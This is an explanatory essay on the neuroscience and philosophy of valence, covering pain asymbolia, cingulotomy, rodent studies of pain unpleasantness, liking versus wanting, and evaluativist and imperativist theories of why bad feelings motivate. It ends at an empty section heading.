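# Why Brains Make Experiences Feel Good or Bad

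## What is a good or bad feeling, and what would it take to explain one?

Valence is how good or bad an experience feels to the one who has it. A toothache has negative valence, and the first mouthful of food after a long walk has positive valence. Psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers all use the term, which *Levels of Valence* (Shuman, Sander and Scherer, 2013) traces to the psychologist Kurt Lewin. He used it for the forces that attract people to desirable objects and repel them from undesirable ones. Here, valence is a property of the experience rather than the object.

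An affective experience is any experience that has valence, which means it falls somewhere on a scale from very unpleasant to very pleasant. *Valence*, by the philosopher Luca Barlassina, lists happiness and orgasm among its pleasant examples, and gives misery, pain and fear as unpleasant ones. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026), a paper on how one might test language models for such states, adds hunger, nausea, fatigue, boredom, humour, the strain of mental effort and "flow", or deep absorption in a task. Relief also counts, since the moment a headache lifts feels good even if the only change is that the pain has stopped. Pain, hunger, boredom, relief and joy otherwise have very little in common as sensations; a burn, for example, has a location in the body, while boredom does not.

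Valence also occurs at a particular time. In Williams's example of a stubbed toe, the pain starts sharply and then slowly fades. This distinguishes valence from the belief that stubbing a toe is bad, which a person holds before the accident and still holds a week later. People can even judge something good or bad while feeling hardly anything. Williams points out that a cool-headed chess player can follow a game from a good position to a bad one without much pleasure or displeasure.

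The valence of a stimulus also depends on the person's current state. Food grows less pleasant as the eater fills up, and the same warm air feels good to someone who is chilled and bad to someone who is already hot. Feelings can be mixed. In an example from Shuman and colleagues, a dieter eating something sugary feels good and bad at once, because it tastes pleasant but works against the dieter's goal. They suggest that people make several such evaluations in parallel, and that these combine into one overall valence when they have to choose. The definition of valence works whether the brain has a single scale or separate systems for pleasant and unpleasant feelings, which neuroscientists have not settled.

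### One burnt hand

When a cook leans on a hot stove ring, several things happen so close together that people ordinarily use one word, "pain", for nearly all of them.

Nociception is the nervous system's detection and signalling of harmful stimuli. In the cook's hand, heat activates nociceptors, nerve cells tuned to damaging heat, pressure or chemicals. Two types of thin nerve fibre, uninsulated C fibres and lightly insulated Aδ fibres, carry the signal to the spinal cord. According to *Nociception versus Pain*, an explainer from the University of California, San Francisco, the basic circuit lies mainly in the spinal cord, although the brain can weaken or strengthen its effects.

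Then the hand jerks away. Neurons in the spinal cord relay the signal to motor neurons, and the arm muscles contract. This withdrawal reflex does not depend on being awake. *Facets and mechanisms of adaptive pain behavior*, a review of how animals protect themselves from injury, cites experiments in which anaesthetised animals also withdrew from heat and pressure. There is a delay before the movement, though it seems instantaneous to the cook. *The Fine Tuning of Pain Thresholds* divides this delay into three parts: the time the signal takes to travel along the nerve, which depends on the fibre's length and conduction speed; the time the central nervous system takes to reach the threshold for a response; and the delay in the motor system.

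The cook feels the burn only after her hand has left the stove. *The value of consciousness* (Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to separate pain from nociception. Her pain came too late to move her hand, which is what most people would say pain is for. If the bad feeling helps her, it does so afterwards, perhaps by keeping her hand under the cold tap for ten minutes or by making her look at the ring before she leans on it again.

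Her pain has two parts. One is the sensation of heat, which has a quality (burning), an intensity and a location (the palm). The other is the unpleasantness, the part that feels bad. The two usually rise and fall together, but not always. *Differential Operant Conditioning of Emotional‐Motivational and Sensory‐Discriminative Pain Responses* gives two everyday exceptions: many people find a painful massage pleasant, and many enjoy the burn of hot chillies. Brain damage can separate the two more drastically, as in pain asymbolia, where people recognise a pain but do not mind it.

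The word "pain" properly refers to the whole experience. In 2020, the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) revised its definition to "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" linked to actual or potential tissue damage, or to something that resembles it. IASP adds that nobody can infer pain from activity in sensory neurons alone. UCSF gives the example of a surgical patient under general anaesthesia, whose heart rate and blood pressure may rise in response to the incision, which is nociception without pain. It also notes that some patients have pain after a stroke without any nociception causing it.

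### Four questions in one

"Why does pain hurt?" combines at least four questions, and a good answer to one can leave the others unanswered.

One question is which brain process makes a feeling unpleasant, and researchers have made real progress on it. *Opioid and Cannabinoid Systems in Pain* describes a lateral set of regions, including the somatosensory cortex, which handles the sensory side of pain, and a medial set, including the anterior cingulate cortex and the insula, which handles the emotional side. Some of the evidence comes from patients who had lost part of the somatosensory cortex but kept the medial regions. When an experimenter stimulated the affected limb, they could not say exactly where the sensation was, or whether it was hot, cold or stinging, but they reported something "clearly unpleasant" coming vaguely from that limb. The connections between these regions partly fit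 this division. *Pain Perception and Modulation* traces nociceptive signals to the anterior cingulate cortex from the thalamus, the amygdala and the insula, but also from the somatosensory cortex, and it gives the cingulate some role in the sensory side too. The two sides of pain are therefore probably less separate in the brain than the lesion cases suggest.

The question might instead be what the unpleasantness does now, in a living animal. An answer would describe its functional role, which is what typically causes the state and what the state then causes in thought and behaviour. A map of brain regions does not show this role, so an investigator has to change the unpleasantness while keeping everything else as steady as possible, and see which behaviour changes with it.

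A biologist may want to know why natural selection favoured good and bad feelings. Nesse and Schulkin (2019), in *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders*, note that genetic differences account for about 40% of the variation in people's sensitivity to pain, which gives selection something to act on. They argue that the unpleasantness of anxiety, jealousy and boredom, like that of pain, helps an animal by motivating it to leave, and later avoid, situations that harm its fitness (roughly, its prospects of leaving descendants). Moncoucy and colleagues propose more generally that evolution first favoured felt valence as a rough signal of how good or bad a bodily state or an outside situation is for survival and reproduction. Thirst, for example, can guide an animal that has no way to measure its own fitness.

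That leaves the question of why anything feels good or bad at all. Barlassina notes that people act on plenty of urges that need not feel good or bad, such as the urge to defecate, and asks why such "affectless commands" don't drive all our behavior. By his account, the puzzle was still unsolved a year after he and Max Khan Hayward published it.

Biologists have four standard questions for explaining a trait, which Nesse and Schulkin take from the ethologist Nico Tinbergen: how the mechanism works, how it develops over a lifetime, what advantage it gave, and how it evolved from earlier forms. One could answer all four about pain without mentioning that it feels like anything, an omission that would matter for pain though not for a kidney.

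### What feathers are for

Of the four questions, those about present role and evolutionary past are the easiest to confuse, because "function" can refer to either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) separates the two senses. In the philosopher Robert Cummins's 1975 account, a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the larger system, whatever its history. A trait's selected function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. For example, noses hold up spectacles well, but natural selection did not favour them for doing so.

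A trait's current use can differ from the reason it first spread, as feathers show. A pigeon uses its feathers mainly for flight, but also for insulation, waterproofing and signalling. Flight cannot be why feathers first spread, though. *The origin and early evolution of feathers* (Xu and Barrett, 2025) reviews fossils of feathered dinosaurs that could not fly. The earliest feathers were simple filaments, most likely useful for insulation, camouflage or display, and feathers suited to flight came later. In 1982, the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba coined the word "exaptation" for this kind of shift, in which a trait that arose for one reason, or for none, comes to serve another use. Selection may then maintain the trait for the new use, so the function it was first selected for can differ from the one it has been selected for recently.

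Pain has the same two sides. Charles Darwin, whom Nesse and Schulkin quote, observed that long-continued pain "causes depression and lessens the power of action", but also that pain is well adapted to make a creature guard itself against sudden harm. Both effects are real, but only protection against harm is plausibly what pain was selected for. Someone with chronic back pain may be depressed and less able to act without getting any of that protection.

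The feather case suggests that the selected function of valence will be hard to establish. Palaeontologists have fossil feathers, yet they still cannot choose confidently among insulation, camouflage and display. Feelings leave no fossils, so claims about why valence evolved have to rely on what it does in living animals and on arguments about what their ancestors would have gained from it. Those claims deserve less confidence than claims about valence's present causal role.

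### Whether anyone is home

A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when you burn your hand. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (1995) distinguished the "easy" problems of consciousness, such as how a brain sorts stimuli, directs attention or reports on its own states, from the hard problem of why experience accompanies any physical or functional process. The easy problems may take a century or two to solve, but solving each one only requires explaining how some mechanism performs a function ("function" here means causal role, with no implication about evolution). On Chalmers's view, the hard problem could remain even after every such function had been explained. Philosophers illustrate this gap with the philosophical zombie, an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a conscious person but has no experience. The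 zombie described in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness* (Fitch, Allen and Roskies, 2025) pulls away from the source of injury, exclaims that it hurt and convinces everyone nearby, but feels nothing. Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, follows from being able to imagine such a creature.

Daniel Dennett thought that the hard problem drew attention to the wrong place. In *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness*, Dennett (2018) returned to a question he had first posed in 1991, "And then what happens?" That is, once some content has entered consciousness, what does it cause, enable or modify? For the cook's burn, the answer includes swearing, running the tap, looking for a blister, switching off the ring, and telling the story at dinner. Dennett complained that many scientists look for the causes of consciousness but pay little attention to its effects. He attributed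 this partly to experimenters' need for clean data, which leads them to restrict people to pressing one of two buttons and so excludes most of what a conscious person could do next. He expected that patient answers to his question would gradually dismantle the hard problem. Chalmers had allowed that experience may well turn out to have a function, but denied that explaining the function would automatically explain the experience.

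Researchers can start work without settling that dispute by studying functional valence, a state that has the causal role of valence whether or not it involves any feeling. Williams sets out several marks of this role that researchers can look for. The state should have a positive and a negative form, and come in degrees. It should arise fairly predictably from the animal's situation, allowing for factors such as hunger. It should also push the animal's behaviour towards more of what is happening when the state is positive and less of it when negative, with a stronger push from a stronger state. An animal that met all these conditions would have functional valence, but it would take a further argument to show that the animal feels anything.

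Williams acknowledges two problems with this approach. First, if consciousness is a matter of functional organisation, part of what valence does may be what makes it conscious, and anything that copied the whole role would also have the feeling. Williams therefore restricts functional valence to the parts of the role that do not themselves make a state conscious. Second, it is hard to decide how closely a system must match the human pattern to count as having functional valence. Some of what pleasure and pain do in people may be essential to valence, and some may be peculiar to human brains, and there may be no single right way to divide the two.

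Campero's *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience* (2024) collects thirteen conditions that researchers have proposed as part of felt valence, which concern decisions, learning or the brain's internal processing. Five proposals about what valence does for an animal need separate examination. Valence may drive action, so that an animal in pain tries to end its situation and an animal enjoying itself carries on. It may let the animal compare food, warmth, safety and rest on a single scale. It may be a teaching signal that makes an animal more likely to repeat what felt good and less likely to repeat what felt bad. It may direct attention, so that an injured animal attends to its injury instead of what it was doing. Or it may steer planning, if an animal can use how good or bad an imagined outcome would feel to decide whether to pursue it.

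## What is lost when pain no longer feels bad?

To learn what the unpleasantness of pain does, we would ideally study a cook who can still report that her palm is burning, and how intensely, but who no longer finds the pain unpleasant. Several conditions come close, and neurologists, surgeons and philosophers have argued about them for most of a century, but none clearly removes only the unpleasantness.

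### People who feel no pain

A few people are born unable to feel pain. *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (Cox et al., 2006) describes six children from three families in northern Pakistan who could feel touch, warmth, cold and pressure but had never felt pain anywhere in the body. They had mutations in SCN9A, a gene for a sodium channel that nociceptors need to signal. All six had bitten and injured their lips or tongue in early childhood, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. Most had also had fractures or bone infections, which were noticed only because the child limped or stopped using a limb. The researchers had started with another boy, a street performer who put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals. He died at about fourteen after jumping off a roof.

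Such histories are good evidence that pain protects people, though it is hard to say how many years of life it adds. Gerrans (2024), in *Pain suffering and the self*, cites a woman who often smelled her own flesh burning before she noticed an injury, yet she was in her sixties by the time doctors recognised her condition. People with another inherited form of insensitivity to pain also cannot sweat, and some die in childhood from overheating, which has little to do with unnoticed wounds.

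People whose nociceptors send almost no signals can't show us what the bad feeling of pain contributes, because they lack information about the damage as well as distress about it. A child who doesn't know she is chewing her tongue will keep chewing, but she might have stopped if she had known, even without feeling distress. To test whether pain protects us by feeling bad or by informing us, researchers need to study someone who gets the information without the unpleasantness.

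### Pain asymbolia

People with pain asymbolia, who do not seem to mind their pain, are the best-known possible examples of pain that no longer feels bad. Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described the first case in 1928. According to Griffith and Kind's *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain* (2023), one patient laughed when Schilder and Stengel hurt her hand, said "oh hurts, that hurts", and then held the hand out further. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain*, a 2021 review, counts about 30 reported cases.

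*Asymbolia for pain* (Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda, 1988) describes six patients who provide much of the evidence. Five had had strokes and one had bleeding from a head injury. Four had damage on the left side of the brain and two on the right. The damage varied in extent but always included the insula, an area of cortex folded beneath the side of the brain. The examiners pricked and pinched the patients, applied heat, squeezed their calves and Achilles tendons, and bent their joints too far. They also made as if to slap or punch them, and brought needles towards their eyes. The patients barely flinched, if at all. None groaned or got angry, and some laughed. Five of the six also ignored spoken threats.

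These patients could still tell roughly when a stimulus became painful. Berthier's team passed an electric current through three of them and asked when it first hurt and when it became intolerable. On average, they first felt pain at 5.1 milliamps, compared with 3.9 for five control subjects. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only three patients, the test could easily have missed a real loss of sensitivity. The range between painful and intolerable was over 600% greater than in the controls. The patients' hearts also sped up and they sweated in response to harmful stimuli, as other people's do. Bain (2014), in *Pains that Don't Hurt*, counts these responses among the reasons to think that the patients really felt pain.

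Bain also reports that, outside such tests, some patients put their fingers into flames and one jammed objects into her eyelids. The patients seemed even worse at learning which situations to avoid than people born without pain, who can at least work out that fire is dangerous. Moncoucy and colleagues think cases like these suggest that nociception alone does not make pain adaptive, because without the valence nothing motivates the patient to end the damage or avoid it next time. The patients would be close to ideal evidence that valence drives action and learning if they had lost only the unpleasantness of pain.

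Griffith and Kind doubt that patients with pain asymbolia felt pain at all. In a 1948 report by Rubins and Friedman, two patients insisted that a pinprick did not hurt even when it drew blood. Two of the ten patients in Schilder and Stengel's 1931 paper remembered the examiners inflicting pain but said they had not felt it. Many patients with asymbolia also had trouble understanding speech, and five of Schilder and Stengel's ten recovered from the asymbolia as their language came back. The original testimony is also muddled. When asked whether a prick to her hand had hurt, one woman said that it had, but that she did not know what it was, and that maybe her heart hurt.

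One can reply that some patients had no language problem, and that anyone who never felt pain should not have received the diagnosis. That seems to me a fair defense of the category, but it leaves very few good cases.

### What have these patients lost?

Suppose at least some asymbolics do feel pain. Bain illustrates the disagreement about them with a burglar alarm. Perhaps the system detects the intruder but the alarm never sounds, or the alarm sounds and nobody comes.

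The philosopher Nikola Grahek, whose book *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* made asymbolia famous among philosophers, thought that damage to the back of the insula stops signals from the limbic system, a set of regions involved in emotion, from joining the sensory signal, as Klein and Duval explain in *Is Pain Asymbolia a Deficit or a Syndrome?* (2023). On his account, the patient still feels a pain with a location and a quality, but it isn't unpleasant and therefore doesn't motivate him to act. Asymbolia reveals more about valence on this interpretation than on any other.

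But the loss of pain's unpleasantness does not explain why patients ignored dangers that had not hurt them yet. One of Stengel's patients recognised the horn of a lorry coming towards him but stayed where he was, and it almost ran him over. People born without pain also lack that unpleasantness, yet they try to get out of the way of such dangers.

Klein argued in *What pain asymbolia really shows* (2015) that asymbolics have lost a general capacity to care about their bodily integrity. If so, this explains their indifference to the lorry, the needles and the spoken threats as well as the pinpricks. It also makes asymbolia much weaker evidence about valence, since indifference to pain is only one effect of a wider indifference to the body. Bain accepts this wider loss but thinks the pain cannot be as unpleasant as before. If it were, we would expect the patients to wince and not to deny that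 it bothers them. He proposes that because they no longer care about their bodies, their experience no longer represents damage as bad, and so the pain stops being unpleasant. His proposal depends on evaluativism, the view that a feeling is bad because it represents something as bad.

Gerrans (2020) argues in *Pain Asymbolia as Depersonalization for Pain Experience* that people with pain asymbolia have lost the sense that their pain is their own. He compares them to people with depersonalisation, who feel detached from themselves. One of these people said that pain felt "as if it were somebody else's pain". In 2020 he attributed asymbolia to underactivity at the front of the insula, but by 2024 he attributed it to a fault at the back, where the lesions in asymbolia are thought to lie. In the newer account, the brain fails to assign signals of damage to the bodily self, so the later processing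 that would produce distress never starts. However, the clearest reports of pain feeling like someone else's seem to come from people with depersonalisation rather than people with asymbolia.

Berthier's patients also failed to pull away from painful stimuli, which is odd because the withdrawal reflex works even under anaesthesia. A person who had lost only the unpleasantness of pain should still jerk a hand away. Perhaps the examiners were looking for a more deliberate response than a reflex. If not, the brain damage must have disrupted more than the unpleasantness of pain.

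### "It hurts, but I don't mind"

Surgeons have sometimes treated severe chronic pain with cingulotomy, in which they destroy small areas of the anterior cingulate cortex, usually on both sides. Afterwards, patients have described their pain as "not particularly bothersome". *The cingulum* (Kollenburg, Arnts and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 24 studies of the operation. It generally counted patients as responders if their pain ratings or their use of painkillers fell by at least 30%. By that standard, 59% of 152 patients had responded within three months, and 77% of 129 at a year or later. These were not all the same patients, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that relief increased over time.

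Rating a pain lower is also not quite the same as not minding it. Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015), in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, point out that most of the early studies had poor controls and that none measured patients' responses to a standard painful stimulus. They found only two studies that did this after a cingulotomy, using painful heat or cold, and in both, patients rated the pain as more intense and more unpleasant after the operation. In another study, most patients still had significant pain a year after surgery but dwelt on it less. The operation may therefore change how much people worry about a pain, or how easily they can turn their attention away from it, rather than how bad it feels from moment to moment.

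Lobotomy, which cuts frontal lobe connections, seems to have had a similar effect. Bain notes that patients said they no longer minded their chronic pain, yet they still winced and pulled away from new pains. He takes this to mean that they were less anxious about pain that was as unpleasant as before. Asymbolics, unlike these patients, did not wince at new pains.

Morphine is a more common example. Patients who take it sometimes say that the pain is still there but no longer troubles them. According to Gerrans, brain imaging shows that even the lowest doses strongly suppress activity in the amygdala, the cingulate and the front of the insula, and that low doses can change emotional responses without affecting the sensory side of pain. Higher doses are less selective. In *Morphine modulation of pain processing in medial and lateral pain pathways*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2009) recorded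 from single neurons in awake rats, in two areas associated with the sensory side of pain and two with the emotional side. An injection of 5 milligrams of morphine per kilogram of body weight weakened responses to painful heat in all four areas. People on large doses of morphine are also less reliable at reporting what they feel.

### Roger

If the insula and the cingulate produced the unpleasantness of pain, a person without them would not find pain unpleasant. Feinstein and colleagues tested this on a man they call Roger. At 28, a viral brain infection destroyed 90% of his insula, 99% of his anterior cingulate cortex and all of his amygdala, on both sides. The infection left him with severe amnesia, but his intelligence and language were normal, and he understood the difference between how strong a pain is and how much it bothers him.

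When he was 55, the researchers put his hand into circulating water at 0 °C on four different days. A curtain hid his hand, and nobody told him in advance whether the water would be cold or pleasantly warm. He could take his hand out if the pain became intolerable. He kept it in the cold water for 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men, most of whom were much younger. His pain rating reached 10 out of 10 in three of the four trials and was 8.7 when he pulled out in the fourth. His ratings of unpleasantness tended to peak sooner than his ratings of intensity. He reported almost no pain with warm water.

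So none of these regions is necessary for pain to feel bad, at least in a brain that has had 27 years to adjust. Feinstein and colleagues suggest that the regions may do more to regulate pain than to produce the feeling, which would explain why Roger's reactions were, if anything, excessive. They add that nobody had replicated Berthier's finding, and that Berthier's patients were tested soon after strokes that had often also damaged neighbouring areas. Roger's case is a problem for Gerrans too, because Roger had lost nearly all of the front and back of the insula without becoming detached from his pain.

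### Neurons for unpleasantness

Researchers can make far more precise changes in a rat or a mouse, but the animal cannot tell them whether it minds, so they compare different kinds of behaviour. One standard measure is how readily the animal lifts a paw away from heat or touch. Another is place preference, which the 2020 review *Central Nervous System Targets* describes as a way to study ongoing pain without poking the animal. An injured rat gets pain relief in one chamber but not in another, and the experimenter later sees where it spends its time. A rat that goes back to the first chamber presumably found the relief rewarding.

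Manipulating opioid receptors in the anterior cingulate cortex can change one of these measures without changing the other. *Mu-opioid and nociceptin receptors show divergent, cell-type-specific actions*, a 2026 review, describes experiments in which researchers relieved rats' pain with a non-opioid drug while blocking opioid receptors in the front part of the cingulate. The drug still reduced the rats' oversensitivity to touch, but they no longer preferred the chamber where they had received it. Destroying the cells that carry mu-opioid receptors, the main target of morphine, had the same effect. The rats still learned to prefer a chamber paired with cocaine, so they could still respond to other rewards. Activating these receptors made injured rats seek out the chamber where this was done, but didn't change their reactions to heat or touch.

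The reward can also depend on whether there is pain to relieve. In *A diencephalic circuit in rats for opioid analgesia but not positive reinforcement*, Waung, Maanum and colleagues (2022) activated mu-opioid receptors in the lateral habenula, a small structure deep in the brain that signals unpleasant states. This reduced signs of pain, but rats that were not in pain did not find it rewarding.

In *An amygdalar neural ensemble that encodes the unpleasantness of pain*, Corder and colleagues (2019) used miniature microscopes to watch individual neurons in the amygdala of freely moving mice. They found a group that responded to painful heat, cold and pinpricks. They then gave the cells that had been active during pain an artificial receptor, so that a drug could switch them off. With these cells silent, the mice still detected the stimulus and withdrew the paw, but they spent less time licking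 and guarding it and made less effort to escape. Their anxiety and their interest in rewards did not change. After a nerve injury, the same group of cells began to respond to light touch, which the mice now avoided.

Corder's laboratory then studied the cingulate. In *Mimicking opioid analgesia in cortical pain circuits* (2026), Oswell and colleagues trained software to score the natural behaviour of mice in pain, and found that morphine mainly reduced behaviours associated with the emotional side of pain. They then used a virus to add an inhibitory switch to the type of cingulate cell that carries mu-opioid receptors. Turning these cells off reproduced much of morphine's effect on pain behaviour and was not itself rewarding.

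The mice fit the case of the cook's burn, where the hand moves before the pain begins. They keep the reflex but lose the behaviour that normally follows it, such as tending the wound and getting away, and presumably the unpleasantness too. I think this is better evidence about what valence does than asymbolia is, because the experimenters changed a chosen set of cells and could compare the same animal with and without them. But it is evidence only about functional valence, since mice can't report what they feel. Behaviour and feeling can differ even in humans. Hagiwara, Garcia-Larrea and colleagues (2020), in *Pain behavior without pain sensation*, describe four people whose epileptic seizures made them behave as though in pain while they reported feeling none. The mouse results also conflict with the case of Roger, who has no amygdala but finds ice water extremely unpleasant. His brain may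 have reorganised over the decades, or human and mouse brains may differ here.

### Liking without wanting

Pleasure and motivation can also be separated. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes liking, the pleasure taken in a reward, from wanting, the drive to obtain it. People usually want what they like, and many researchers long thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure.

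Berridge measured liking separately by using rats' facial reactions. An experimenter drips a solution into the rat's mouth through a fine tube, so the rat does not have to want it or seek it. Sugar makes rats lick their lips and stick out their tongues rhythmically, while bitter quinine makes them gape and shake their heads. Human babies react in much the same way. The reactions depend on more than taste, since rats start to gape at a sweet solution after it has been followed by sickness. But rats make some of the same faces after surgeons have disconnected most of the forebrain, so a face alone is not proof that the animal feels pleasure. Berridge puts "liking" in quotation marks when he means the measurable reaction.

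*What is the role of dopamine in reward* (Berridge and Terry Robinson, 1998) describes rats that had nearly all the dopamine destroyed in the relevant parts of their brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved beside their food without tube feeding, yet they still licked as usual when sugar was put in their mouths. Peciña and colleagues (2003) studied mutant mice whose brains had about 70% more dopamine available than normal. These mice ate and drank more, and ran to a sweet reward with fewer pauses and distractions, but their faces showed no extra liking. Liking increases when researchers stimulate opioid receptors in certain small "hedonic hotspots", one of which occupies about a cubic millimetre of the rat's nucleus accumbens. Damage to another, in the ventral pallidum, can make a rat gape at sugar.

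Robinson and Berridge built a theory of addiction on this distinction. They argue that repeated drug use makes the dopamine system increasingly sensitive to the drug and to anything associated with it, such as a lighter or a street corner. Craving can therefore grow while the pleasure stays the same or fades, and the craving can return after years of abstinence. Similarly, some people with Parkinson's disease begin to gamble compulsively when they take medicines that imitate dopamine, and they often stop on a lower dose.

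The starving rats are a problem for the simple idea that pleasure drives behaviour, since they apparently felt pleasure but did nothing to get more of it. Pleasure might still shape what an animal comes to want. Peter Dayan has proposed that liking helps animals learn in roughly this way, by giving an early estimate of how good something will turn out to be.

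## How could a bad feeling get an animal to act?

When a cook touches a hot stove, a reflex pulls her hand away before she feels pain, and that reflex doesn't need the brain. In 1917 the neurologist George Riddoch described withdrawal reflexes in people with completely severed spinal cords, whose brains could receive no signal from the limb that moved.

Pain continues to affect behaviour after the limb is safe. Injured animals guard the wound, rest, seek relief and stay away from the place where they got hurt. In *Pain*, Seymour describes pain's core function as motivational, meaning that it directs behaviour away from harm in both the short and the long term.

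Unlike the reflex, these actions involve a choice. A fixed response is enough for a hand on a hot ring because the only sensible thing to do is pull it away. A deer with a sore leg could lie still, limp to the river or run from a wolf, and the best option depends on information that never reaches its spinal cord. The deer also can't see how well its leg has healed. *Homeostasis After Injury* (2025) treats this as a decision under uncertainty, in which the animal has to estimate the state of the injury and can learn more by using the injured part, but incurs a penalty for doing so. In the simulations, this penalty could lead to a state like chronic pain even after the injured tissue had stopped sending signals, presumably because an animal that avoids using its leg doesn't find out that the leg is better.

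### A report or a command

Philosophers disagree about how a bad feeling could get an animal to act. Much of the dispute is about whether the feeling is more like a report, such as "The ring is hot", or a command, such as "Take your hand off the ring!" A report is true or false, while a command is neither, though someone can obey or ignore it.

According to evaluativism, the view behind Bain's account of asymbolia, an unpleasant pain represents damage to the body as bad. In *On Valence*, Carruthers (2023) extends this view to all affective experience and takes the badness to be adaptive disvalue, which is roughly how much something threatens the animal's fitness. The animal doesn't need a concept of fitness, or even of badness. Carruthers compares valence to the rough sense of number that lets people and many animals see which of two groups is larger without counting.

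In Carruthers's account, valence motivates only indirectly. When a hiker meets a bear, her brain appraises it as dangerous. This appraisal speeds up her heart, prepares her muscles to run, and makes her feel bad, all at once. The urge to run comes from the appraisal rather than from the bad feeling. The feeling affects what she decides to do next and keeps her attention on the bear, which can strengthen the urge. Carruthers's best argument is that valence is useful in making decisions because it carries information about what is good or bad for an animal. Choosing whatever feels best would be a terrible policy if feelings did not track value at all. He thinks that once we accept this, we explain nothing more by claiming that valence also commands the animal to act.

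The usual reply, which goes back to David Hume, is that information about how things are does not move anyone who doesn't already care about it. Kauppinen (2020), in *Relational Imperativism About Affective Valence*, points out that a person could apparently think "That's bad for me, but I don't care about it". Carruthers can answer that he never claimed that valence moves us directly. A harder case for evaluativism is Barlassina's example of a man who eats a hot pepper and rushes to the fridge for milk, although he knows that his mouth is undamaged. An evaluativist could compare this to an optical illusion, which persists even when we know better, but the man still acts on the burning feeling, while nobody tries to straighten a stick that looks bent in water.

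Imperativism is the view that a feeling is bad because its content is a command. In world-directed imperativism, the command concerns the body or its surroundings. Colin Klein began with hunger, thirst and itching, which he thinks work like a fire alarm. They interrupt what we are doing and get us to act, without giving us much information about what is wrong. He thinks pain works this way too. In one of his examples, a weightlifter's back begins to hurt during a lift. The weightlifter can't tell whether he has injured himself, is about to, or is only tired, but he has no doubt that he should stop.

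Klein sought to explain the sensory side of pain as a command to protect the body. Kauppinen reads him as explaining pain's unpleasantness by a further command not to have the sensation, while Carruthers thinks Klein has no theory of unpleasantness. In *Imperative Transparency* (2021), Manolo Martínez applies the world-directed view to unpleasantness itself, arguing that the painfulness of pain depends on a command to fix or prevent damage to the body.

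The main attraction of this view is that it builds in motivation, since a command is already directed at action. Carruthers objects that it confuses valence with the urge to act, which he treats as a separate effect of the same appraisal. The right command is also hard to identify. Barlassina and Max Khan Hayward point out that depression is unpleasant even when a person has no urge to do anything. They add that agonising hunger drives us to get more of something, so a bad feeling cannot simply be a command to get less of something in the world. Kauppinen answers that the hungry person's command is to stop lacking food. *Pain experiences and their link to action* (2020) argues more generally that imperativists have not found a command that is both necessary and sufficient for pain.

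Barlassina and Hayward prefer reflexive imperativism, in which the command is about the experience itself. An unpleasant experience has the content "Less of me!" and a pleasant one has the content "More of me!" The man with the burning mouth drinks milk to end the burning, whatever he believes about damage. The same two commands cover moods, bodily pleasures and pains, including those with no obvious object. In *Beyond good and bad*, Barlassina (2020) agrees with Carruthers that all affective experiences share the same kind of valence, but argues that reflexive imperativism explains this better by Carruthers's own standards.

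Martínez doubts that evolution would produce a state whose purpose is to end itself. He compares it to a machine that Marvin Minsky invented and Claude Shannon built, which did nothing except switch itself off. Ending a pain helps an animal only if its body benefits, so he thinks the command must be about the body. This is a good objection to the claim that pain was selected for ending itself, but it's less clear that it shows the command is about the body. For most of evolutionary history, animals had few ways to end a pain without also protecting the injured part, so a command to reduce the pain itself ("less of me") could have protected them well enough.

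Carruthers also objects that people often stare at a gruesome accident even though looking at it is unpleasant. A command to have less of that experience should make them look away. Barlassina could reply that curiosity sometimes outweighs the command, just as a runner's ambition can outweigh exhaustion. But that wouldn't explain why the unpleasantness seems to draw people's attention.

### Taking a pill for a headache

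Most people who take a painkiller for a headache want the headache to stop, not to repair something in their heads. Reflexive imperativism can explain this. On this view, the headache's content is the command "less of me", and taking a painkiller is an effective way to obey it.

Evaluativists hold that a headache represents something in the head as bad, so they need to explain why we would take a pill to get rid of the representation. Philosophers call this the "killing the messenger" problem, after Plutarch's story that Tigranes beheaded the man who brought him news of an approaching enemy. Bain replies that unpleasantness is bad in itself. If having an unpleasant pain is the same thing as representing damage as bad in a certain way, then being in that state is also bad, and we have a reason to end it.

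World-directed imperativists face the same problem, which Kauppinen calls "shooting the officer". He thinks they can give Bain's answer, but admits that it is incomplete. A state can be bad for someone who doesn't want to be rid of it, so we still need to explain why people want to be rid of bad states.

Martínez explains why we take painkillers by comparing pain to spam. Pains often keep pushing us to act when there is nothing useful to do, and they take up attention and disturb sleep, so it is reasonable to silence them. Barlassina and Hayward object that, if this were right, people would take a painkiller only after realising that they could do nothing more about the damage, but people often take one straight away.

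Martínez responds that people avoid many experiences quickly and without deliberating. In one study, people with a spider phobia spent less time looking at pictures of spiders than others did. A general tendency to avoid distressing experiences explains this behaviour, so there is no need to suppose that seeing a spider includes a command to stop seeing it. Martínez thinks something similar happens with pain. He cites a 1983 model by Lethem and colleagues, which contrasts people who treat pain as a temporary nuisance with people who mainly try to avoid it. Avoidance is more common among anxious patients and tends to make them worse off. This suggests that wanting to escape the pain itself is at least partly separate from feeling it, though it doesn't show that an ordinary dislike of headaches is a form of anxiety.

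Kauppinen adds a second feeling, which is displeasure about being in pain. The pain of a toothache motivates someone to get the tooth fixed, and her displeasure about the pain motivates her to take a painkiller. The second feeling helps explain other bad feelings, though it seems unnecessary for toothaches and headaches. A grieving person mostly wants the dead person back, and would not necessarily want a pill that ended the grief. A hiker facing a bear wants to get away from it, even if she has a pill that would remove her fear faster than running would.

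Barlassina could say that taking the pill would leave the hiker in much more pain a minute later, when the bear caught her. That is a good reason to run, but it isn't part of her present fear if that fear's only content is "less of me". Reflexive imperativism gives the simplest account of the headache, but it has more trouble with fear and grief, which people don't always want to get rid of. A separate desire to avoid unpleasantness fits all these cases better, because it can be strong in one and weak in another.

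### A reason or only a push

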